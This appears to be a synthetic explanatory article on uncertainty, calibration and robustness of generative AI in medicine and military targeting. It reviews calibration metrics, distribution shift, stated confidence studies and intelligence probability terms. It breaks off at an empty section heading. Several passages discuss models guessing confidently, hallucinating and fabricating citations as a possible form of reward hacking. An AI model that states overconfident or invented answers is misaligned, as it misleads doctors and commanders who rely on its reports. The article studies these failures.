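# Uncertainty and robustness of generative AI in medical and military decisions

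## What calibration and robustness mean when a model informs a decision

A generative model produces new text, images or other content by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text. Clinicians use them to draft notes and look up answers to medical questions, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to summarise reports, write assessments and help propose targets. Their output may contain hallucinations, which are fluent statements that read as fact but are false or unsupported by the source material. Readers cannot tell these from true statements by the wording alone.

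How much a doctor or an officer can rely on such output depends largely on the system's calibration and robustness. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy and calibration when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because of an adversary. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians worked with calibration long before language models existed, but their systems produced numbers. A language model produces prose, so it is less obvious where a numerical measure of confidence should come from.

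### How a language model arrives at a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, conditional on all the text so far. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, a procedure that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as drawing one token at a time from the conditional distribution. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

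$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model writes "The scan shows no fracture" in five tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, about 0.15, is the chance that the model produces this exact string. It is a poor guide to the chance that the bone is intact, partly because the model also assigns probability to other wordings of the same claim, such as "No fracture is visible on the scan".

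*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes other difficulties besides competition between wordings. People write about the world selectively. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so even a perfect model of text would give a skewed picture of what colour bananas are. A model's probabilities also depend on what its developers trained it to do. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that learned from faithful reports of past tosses would put 60% on "heads", but a model tuned to give the right answer as often as possible should put 100% on it, since heads is always the better bet. Wagner and Abend conclude that the overconfidence researchers find in token probabilities is a "category error" rather than a failure of calibration, because nobody designed those probabilities to match the chance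 of being right. The distinction hardly matters to a clinician, because in either case the probability is not the chance that the claim is true.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that language models are miscalibrated even when the text itself fixes the odds. In one example, the passage implies that the next word should be "red" with probability 98/197 and "blue" with probability 99/197. The experimenters compare those values with the model's probabilities, adding up variants of each word that differ only in capitals or spacing. On Wagner and Abend's account, we should expect this miscalibration from a model tuned to give the single best answer, which here is "blue" by a small margin.

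Ordinary training also produces false statements even when the data have no faults. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model had learned what a birthday looks like in text, but no pattern links a person's name to a date, so a birthday that is rare in the training data is almost impossible to learn. The paper proves a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later tuning can lower that rate.

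### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, the share of correct answers among those with confidence *p* equals *p*. Nobody can check that for every value with a finite number of cases, so in practice evaluators sort the answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

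$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, |B_m| the number in bin *m*, acc the share of them that are right and conf their average confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine animal pictures and five bins, of which three contain any cases:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap × share of cases |
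|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, about 0.104. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine answers give about 0.18, so ECE values from studies that binned differently are not directly comparable. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can tell cases apart. If seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

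For this reason evaluators often report the Brier score as well, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The outcome *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) lists the score among the proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. The score doesn't require grouping forecasts into bins, and it penalises a cat-labeller who gives every picture the same probability.

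Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, or sick patients from healthy ones, whatever its numerical scale. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a model gives two sick patients a 90% probability of illness and eight healthy ones 60%, its AUC is a perfect 1. But its probabilities add up to 6.6 expected cases when there are only two, and a doctor who treats everyone above 50% will treat all ten patients.

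Real risk scores show a milder version of this problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that an earlier study had checked on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration; NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham 206. Someone choosing on AUC alone would pick NICE Framingham and select nearly twice as many men for treatment.

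Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because the model's ranking of cases is intact and only the scale of its scores is off. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were overconfident, and that rescaling the scores with one parameter, fitted on held-out cases, corrected most of the overconfidence on most datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of image classifier were both highly accurate and well calibrated. So a network's age or size is not much of a guide to its calibration, which needs to be measured for each system.

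### Noise in the world and gaps in the model

A probability of 50% can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples including the spread of cancer cells and flare-ups of multiple sclerosis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, Kalai's birthday is a fixed date, but the model lacks that information.

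The difference affects what to do next. If a doctor is unsure because the model has seen few patients like this one, a test or a specialist may resolve the question. If the disease relapses at random, more information will not help much and she has to plan for both outcomes. Similarly, another drone pass may show whether the shape under a camouflage net is an ambulance, but no imagery can reveal an order the opposing commander has not yet decided to give. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that language models have no mechanism for distinguishing these two kinds of uncertainty. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers looks the same whether the outcome is random or its training data was lacking.

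### Robustness and distribution shift

Every measurement so far applies to a model on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the streets of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. The table below groups the main kinds of shift by what has changed. The hospital equipment example comes from the same brief, the regional hospital and fertility clinic examples come from Van Calster and colleagues, and the rest are hypothetical.

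| What changes | In medicine | In military use |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | A model for reading scans moves to a hospital with different equipment | An image classifier built on desert photographs meets vehicles in snow |
| How common the condition is (prevalence shift) | A risk score from a university hospital moves to a regional one with fewer such patients | A warning model built on wartime radio traffic runs in peacetime, when few messages are hostile |
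| What the inputs imply (concept shift) | Fertility clinics transfer fewer embryos and freeze more, so the same patient record implies a different chance of a birth | An opponent begins to move missile launchers in civilian lorries |
| Someone alters the inputs on purpose (adversarial shift) | Somebody plants a false entry in a patient's record | An opponent sets out decoys |

Prevalence shift can ruin a model's calibration without affecting its discrimination. If 30% of the patients at a university hospital have a disease, a certain pattern of findings there might mean an 80% chance of it. In a clinic where 5% have the disease, the same findings mean about a 33% chance, by Bayes' rule. A model calibrated at the hospital would give probabilities that are too high for the clinic's patients, but it would still rank them correctly relative to one another, so the AUC would not reveal the error.

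Real shifts are less orderly than that. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model's risk estimates in Innsbruck were too high overall and too extreme at both ends, although the higher prevalence alone would lead one to expect estimates that were too low. Other differences between the two groups outweighed the difference in prevalence, and researchers needed data from Innsbruck to discover this.

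Shift also makes it harder for a system to detect inputs it can't handle. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a page with a squashed bug on it. The system must assign the ten digits probabilities that add up to one, so some digit gets a positive probability even though the bug isn't a digit. A language model can at least write "I don't know", though how often it does so depends on training. But Atf and colleagues warn that slight changes in a language model's settings or in the wording of a question can change its answer.

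### What a wrong probability costs

Calibration earns its importance at the point where a probability turns into an action. Suppose that missing a disease costs 20 times as much as referring a healthy patient to a specialist, and count the cost of a correct decision as zero. For a patient with probability *p* of disease, not referring has an expected cost of 20*p* and referring has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is the cheaper choice when

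$$20p>1-p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx 4.8\%$$

In general, the probability threshold for acting is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. The 20% threshold for heart disease fits a judgement that a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Suppose a model gives a 2% risk to each of 1,000 patients whose true risk is 8%. If the model were right, 20 of them would be ill. Sending everyone home would then cause a loss of 20 × 20 = 400 units, and referring everyone a loss of 980, so the clinic sends them home. In fact 80 are ill, and sending them home causes a loss of 80 × 20 = 1,600 units, compared with 920 for referring them all. Because of the model's error, the clinic misses 80 cases, and its loss is 680 units higher than if it had referred everyone.

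This miscalibration barely affects the usual scores. The gap is six percentage points, which many evaluators would accept as good calibration, and the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0036. If the model had given 60% to patients whose true risk was 90%, the gap would have been five times as large, but no decision would have changed because both figures are far above the 4.8% threshold. Users need good calibration near the threshold for their decision, and an average over all confidence levels can hide poor calibration there.

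When a false alarm is the worse error, the threshold rises. If striking the wrong target is, say, 50 times as bad as letting a real one go, the formula allows a strike only above 50/51, or about 98%. A model that gives 99% where the truth is 90% would then lead to 100 wrong strikes in every 1,000, whereas an accurate 90% would have ruled out all 1,000. The factor of 50 is arbitrary, and the law of war does not let a commander decide by this arithmetic alone. Rudner and Toner also caution that there is no particular reason to trust a classifier's score of 99.9% more than one of 95%.

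### A conclusion with no probability

Many generative systems don't give probabilities with their answers. Suppose a model drafts an intelligence report on a brigade leaving its barracks, and the evidence supports a routine exercise at 45%, a relocation at 35% and preparation for an attack at 20%. The report reads, "The brigade is conducting a routine exercise." That is the most likely explanation, but it has a 55% chance of being wrong.

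A commander for whom being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as a needless alert should raise the alert at any probability of attack above 10%. She can apply that threshold if the system reports a probability. If it gives her only a sentence stating a conclusion, she must guess a probability from the tone or treat the conclusion as settled. The choice of how much risk to accept then passes from her to whatever process picked the sentence. The system also becomes harder to check afterwards, because an inspector can count how many reports were right but cannot calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) without stated confidences. Even well-calibrated internal probabilities do not solve this, because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, calibration inside the model does not by itself reach the user.

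Standard tests encourage models to state answers without expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scheme, the threshold formula gives a threshold of zero for answering, so a model gets its best expected score by always guessing. The scheme also favours a specific date over "sometime in autumn". Deducting points for errors would reward abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person when uncertainty is too high.

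### The same error rate in different jobs

A model's error rate means little unless we also know how much harm an error does, who could notice it and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a model gets 2 statements in 100 wrong. When it drafts a clinical note, the doctor who was in the room reads the draft. If she catches nine errors in ten, 2 wrong statements in 1,000 remain, and later readers can still correct many of those. When the same model answers patients' questions about drug doses directly, nobody who knows the facts checks its answers first. When it proposes targets, 1,000 proposals contain 20 wrong ones. If the reviewers work from the same reports as the model and catch only half, 10 remain, and nobody can undo a strike. These catch rates are invented. The real ones depend on time pressure and on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without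 checking it.

A project at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, set out to combine uncertainty estimates for machine-learning predictions with a field-specific model of the consequences of errors. Its intended uses included monitoring for nuclear proliferation and surveillance of the weapons stockpile. Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov, who also had national-security backgrounds, argued in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (2019) that medical AI needed a formal discipline of uncertainty quantification like the one in nuclear stockpile stewardship. Begoli told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in an interview that supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests in stewardship, so scientists need another way to establish how far they can trust the results. He put medical AI "very far behind". Kompa, Snoek and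 Beam made a similar case in *Second opinion needed* (2021) and wrote that the uncertainty of individual predictions was still often neglected.

Begoli himself named the comparison's weak point, which is the absence of theory. Nuclear physicists can check a simulation against equations that predict how a system should behave, but no such equations exist for a network that learned from data. The problem is harder for a language model than for a program that reads scans, because the program picks from a short list of labels, while a paragraph can be wrong in any number of ways. Rudner and Toner do not expect a mathematical guarantee to fill the gap soon. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to build sets of answers with a chosen error rate, comes closest, but it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Rudner and Toner write that, without unrealistic assumptions, the best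 developers can do is build models that quantify uncertainty well on carefully designed tests.

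## Confidence that the model states in words or numbers

The simplest way to find out how far to trust a model's answer is to ask the model. The user asks for its confidence, either in the original question or in a follow-up, and the model returns a number such as 90 or a phrase such as "very likely". Anyone can read the result, and the method works with any system that accepts text, including commercial models whose makers do not release token probabilities. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) name both advantages in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* and note that the alternatives are harder for end users to interpret.

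The weakness of stated confidence is that the number is generated text, like the rest of the answer. A model writes "90" because "90" is a probable continuation of the conversation, and nothing in that process ensures that answers marked "90" are right nine times in ten. The only way to check is to collect many answers with their stated confidence and count how often they are right at each level.

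### Six models and 2,000 medical questions

Boie and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin did this count with MedMCQA, a bank of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions at the level of undergraduate medical exams. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties and put all 2,000 to six commercial models. In the first prompt, they asked the model to act as an experienced physician, explain its answer and pick an option. In the second, they repeated the question with the model's answer and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They divided the score by 100, treated it as a probability, and computed accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in each specialty. The table gives the averages over the 20 specialties, with the error rate calculated from the accuracy.

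| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. GPT-5-mini got as many questions right as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its ECE was about 50% higher. Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy and fifth on ECE. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemini's ECE was 0.094 and its error rate was 0.096. Boie and colleagues also found it overconfident, so it probably stated near-certainty in almost every answer. If so, its confidence scores would do little to help a doctor identify the wrong answers.

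Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin, where accuracy was also highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest and the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suspect the reason is that skin diseases are common in the training data and questions on preventive medicine have more debatable answers. They did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so this is a guess. Their recommendation to report calibration separately for each specialty doesn't depend on this explanation.

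Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because each ECE comes from only 100 questions and chance inflates the measure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on all 100 questions. The share it gets right will seldom be exactly 90%, and its ECE will average about 0.024. If the same answers fall into four bins of 25, the average rises to about 0.05. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.060 is therefore likely to be noise, and its lead of 0.003 over GPT-5 is too small to show that it is better calibrated. GPT-4o's 0.127 is too large for chance alone to explain. Boie and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they add that models may use the 0–100 scale differently. The test also used multiple-choice questions, whereas in a consultation nobody lists the possible answers first.

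### An ECE of 0.10 is not an error rate

Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 means "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Each of the four invented models below gives all its answers the same confidence.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers per 100 |
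|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 50, none of them confident |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 30, none of them confident |

The first model is underconfident and makes half as many errors as the remark implies. There is a version of the claim that does hold. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and

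$$1-\text{acc}=(1-\text{conf})+(\text{conf}-\text{acc})\;\ge\;\text{conf}-\text{acc}=\text{ECE}$$

Such a model is wrong at least as often as its ECE, though not necessarily with high confidence. The remark is therefore more accurate for the overconfident models in this study than for models in general. Even for these models, ECE is a crude estimate of the error rate. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had nearly the same ECE, but one was wrong 11.4% of the time and the other 15.4%. A hospital that wants to know how often a model is confidently wrong should count the wrong answers among those the model gave with more than, say, 90% confidence.

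### Wording that does not follow the evidence

Most users never ask a model for a number to express its confidence, and judge it from the tone instead. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone matches the evidence, using four guidelines on the colon and rectum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). The panels that write such guidelines grade both the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it. A weak recommendation leaves room for a doctor and patient to decide otherwise.

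The researchers wrote a short clinical case for each of the 59 recommendations and asked GPT-5 (version 5.2, in December 2025) for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether the content agreed with the guideline and whether the wording fitted the two grades. For example, an answer failed on wording if it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation. Maida and colleagues call the fit between wording and grades calibration, but it concerns tone, not how often answers are right.

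| Recommendations | Number | Content agreed | Wording fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| Strong | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Weak | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| All, with the changed prompt | 59 | 57 | 56 |

GPT-5 reproduced the weak recommendations as accurately as the strong ones but worded two-thirds of them too firmly. Someone who checked its answers against the guideline for content alone would have passed nearly all of them. (The subgroup counts for wording add up to 43 and 45 instead of 44, so the paper has miscounted an answer or two, too few to change the pattern.)

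The changed prompt told GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its response accordingly. Its wording was then appropriate in 56 cases, an improvement very unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain in content from 54 to 57 could easily be due to chance. It seems that GPT-5 could often word its responses with suitable caution but did not do so unprompted. However, the scoring focused on excessive firmness, so a model that hedged everything might also have scored well, and the paper doesn't break down the second round's results by strength of recommendation.

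The study's design raises other doubts. The specialists knew the grades when they scored the answers, the lead author helped to write the cases and scored the responses, and GPT-5 answered each case only once per prompt. The prompt also asked for exactly what the specialists were looking for. Maida and colleagues fairly call the work a proof of concept. In a clinic, the prompt would help only if every user remembered to type it or the hospital built it into the software.

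### Why models come out overconfident

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues show why this stage favours a kind of calibration. For each real text the model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that text. Take a group of texts *A* that makes up a share *p*(*A*) of real text and to which the model gives total probability *p̂*(*A*). Now multiply the model's probabilities for that group by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. At *s* = 1 the average penalty *L* changes at the rate

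$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

If the model gives 70% probability to texts that make up 60% of the data, the penalty rises at a rate of 0.1 as those probabilities are scaled up, so shrinking them slightly lowers it. Training moves the model in that direction until the gap closes.

The second stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers reward answers that people prefer or that score well on tasks, but neither reward closes gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's charts, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes the worse calibration to human-feedback training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and to fine-tuning that sharpens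 the model's probabilities.

Losing the first kind of calibration is not necessarily a fault. A model with this calibration that learned from a finite amount of text can still be expected to make up answers about facts that are rare in its data, such as Kalai's birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. They argue that the problem is that developers evaluate models for accuracy, which encourages hallucination.

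Most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but its rubric may put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

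For the 2026 article the same group tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they did not, the system abstained. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who watched only the accuracy column would have rejected the safeguard. The proposed remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question. A test might say that the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains by answering when

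$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>t$$

At a threshold of 75%, a model loses three points for a wrong answer, and at 90% it loses nine. Testers can see whether the model abstains more as the penalty increases, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

Wei Xing argues in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay carried by Live Science, that users want confident answers and that working out how certain an answer is takes more computing than guessing. That argument is about consumer products. A confident error does much more harm in a hospital or a defence ministry than in an answer to a trivia question, so these institutions may accept a slower system that abstains. Abbott argues in a newsletter post on the 2025 paper that training teaches models to write fluently, so nobody should expect them to tell valid statements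 from invalid ones. This goes too far, because a model's output does carry some sign of validity. GPT-4 was calibrated on exam questions before post-training, and abstaining when two answers disagreed cut errors.

Experiments that change the reward give the incentive argument some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward for truthfulness. On a test of writing biographies, the trained model made fewer claims but nearly as many correct ones. The average general-skills score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. The all-or-nothing scoring that Kalai and colleagues condemn encourages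 guessing because it counts silence as failure, whereas this reward doesn't penalise a model for leaving out a doubtful claim.

Nobody has yet shown that the reward caused the overconfidence in released models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied this question through fabricated citations. He preregistered his predictions and put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and others also post-trained. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated on questions where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it was not. Models could produce the same figures simply by following requests for citations,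 and he sums up the case for reward as "possibly, but not proven".

### Words of probability in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies had trouble expressing confidence in words long before language models existed. According to a history published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines. The prewar estimate of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, issued in October 2002, used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring evaluators to check whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and a directive followed in 2007.

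The current U.S. intelligence standard for analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 and has since amended. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same probability ranges.

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
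| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, and an analyst who does so must add a note that corresponding terms mean the same thing. The directive has no term for certainty that an event will or will not happen.

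ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, which depends on the quality and quantity of sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "The brigade will probably return to barracks within a week," and then, in a separate sentence, "We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on one source." The reader then knows that one more source could change the estimate. A single score from 0 to 100 merges likelihood and confidence. That does little harm in an exam question, but a forecast score of 60 could mean a well-founded 60% chance or a hunch. Medical guidelines make a similar distinction when they grade the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence for it, and GPT-5 tended to blur that distinction.

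The bands can be too wide to settle a decision. The commander in the earlier example should raise the alert at any probability of attack above 10%, but "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so it doesn't tell her whether to raise it. The scale also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reprints ODNI's explanation of its terms, which warns that the judgements do not come from statistical analysis unless the report says so. The same document notes that British practice apparently uses different ranges, which could confuse allies who share reports.

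*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies, which found that people broadly agree on what most of 52 expressions of probability mean, with "possible" a notable exception. According to the paper, language models translate such words into numbers much as people do, but a model's prior beliefs about the statement distort the number. This could affect summaries of intelligence. If an analyst calls an attack by a long-peaceful neighbour "likely", a model that assigns the event a low prior probability may interpret the word as weaker than the intended 55–80% and pass on a softer warning. The paper also cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence models express in words is less reliable than the confidence derived from their token probabilities, and more prone to overconfidence.

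Models use probability words much less consistently when they choose the words themselves. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) assigns a mean probability to each phrase that a model uses. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the means were 1.000 for "pretty sure", 0.710 for "I think", 0.677 for "almost certain" and 0.355 for "very likely", which is in the ICD 203 range for "unlikely". For the older GPT-3.5 on medical questions, they were 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely". Figures this extreme may come from phrases that occurred only a few times, so they can't be treated as fixed meanings. But they show that a model can use approved vocabulary without the approved meaning. An agency that instructs a model to write in ICD 203 terms would still have to check how often statements marked "likely" came true.

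Developers can also train models to choose words that match their numerical confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to train models to pick the hedge whose usual interpretation fits their confidence in a claim. The researchers estimate that confidence by comparing the claim with other answers the model gives to the same question. The model therefore learns to state a claim firmly if it recurs in nearly every answer, even if it is false.

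## Uncertainty measured from token probabilities and repeated answers

A developer can compute a confidence score from the probabilities of a model's tokens, the variation among its repeated answers to the same question, or the network's internal activations, instead of asking the model to rate itself. These methods need more access or more computing than asking for a score from 0 to 100, so they are worth using only if they separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does.

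### The probability of the answer letter

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. The answer is a single letter, so probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer, and the probability of "B" can serve directly as confidence in option B. The model computes this probability anyway, so the score requires no extra computation.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared this score with stated confidence. In 2024 they gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams, asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and read the letter's probability from the programming interface. They left out Claude and Gemini because neither offered token probabilities at the time. The table shows six of the nine models.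 Its last two columns split each model's answers at the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability | Right above the cut-off | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
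| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

An AUC of 0.5 means that a score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and the AUC of stated confidence was close to that for several models. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, leaving about 277 errors. Sending every answer below its token-probability cut-off to a doctor would require about 710 reviews and leave 36 errors unreviewed. The best cut-off on stated confidence would require about 970 reviews and leave 72 errors unreviewed. Both sets of figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions.

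Token probabilities are useful for ranking answers but should not be read as the chance that an answer is correct. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% falls below it and counts as doubtful. The Brier score, which also reflects calibration, was barely better for GPT-4o's token probabilities (0.09) than for its stated confidence (0.10). A hospital would have to rescale the probabilities on its own cases or use them only to rank answers, as conformal prediction does.

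The score also worked best for the most accurate models. On the exam used in mainland China, the AUC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama, probably because those models saw little Chinese text in training. A small model's token probabilities are therefore least useful for identifying unreliable answers in the areas it knows least about.

Token probabilities were a worse measure of uncertainty when they were combined over a whole answer. When Bentegeac and colleagues combined the probabilities of every token in the response instead of using the letter alone, the AUC dropped for every model, for example from 0.84 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1-70b. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) had ten open models write full answers to 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties and averaged the token probabilities over each answer. Most scores that needed only one pass through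 the model did badly on both calibration and discrimination. This is compatible with the better results for the letter alone, because most tokens in a full paragraph are grammar and phrasing, and they outweigh the one or two that state the diagnosis.

### Next-word probability and the probability of disease

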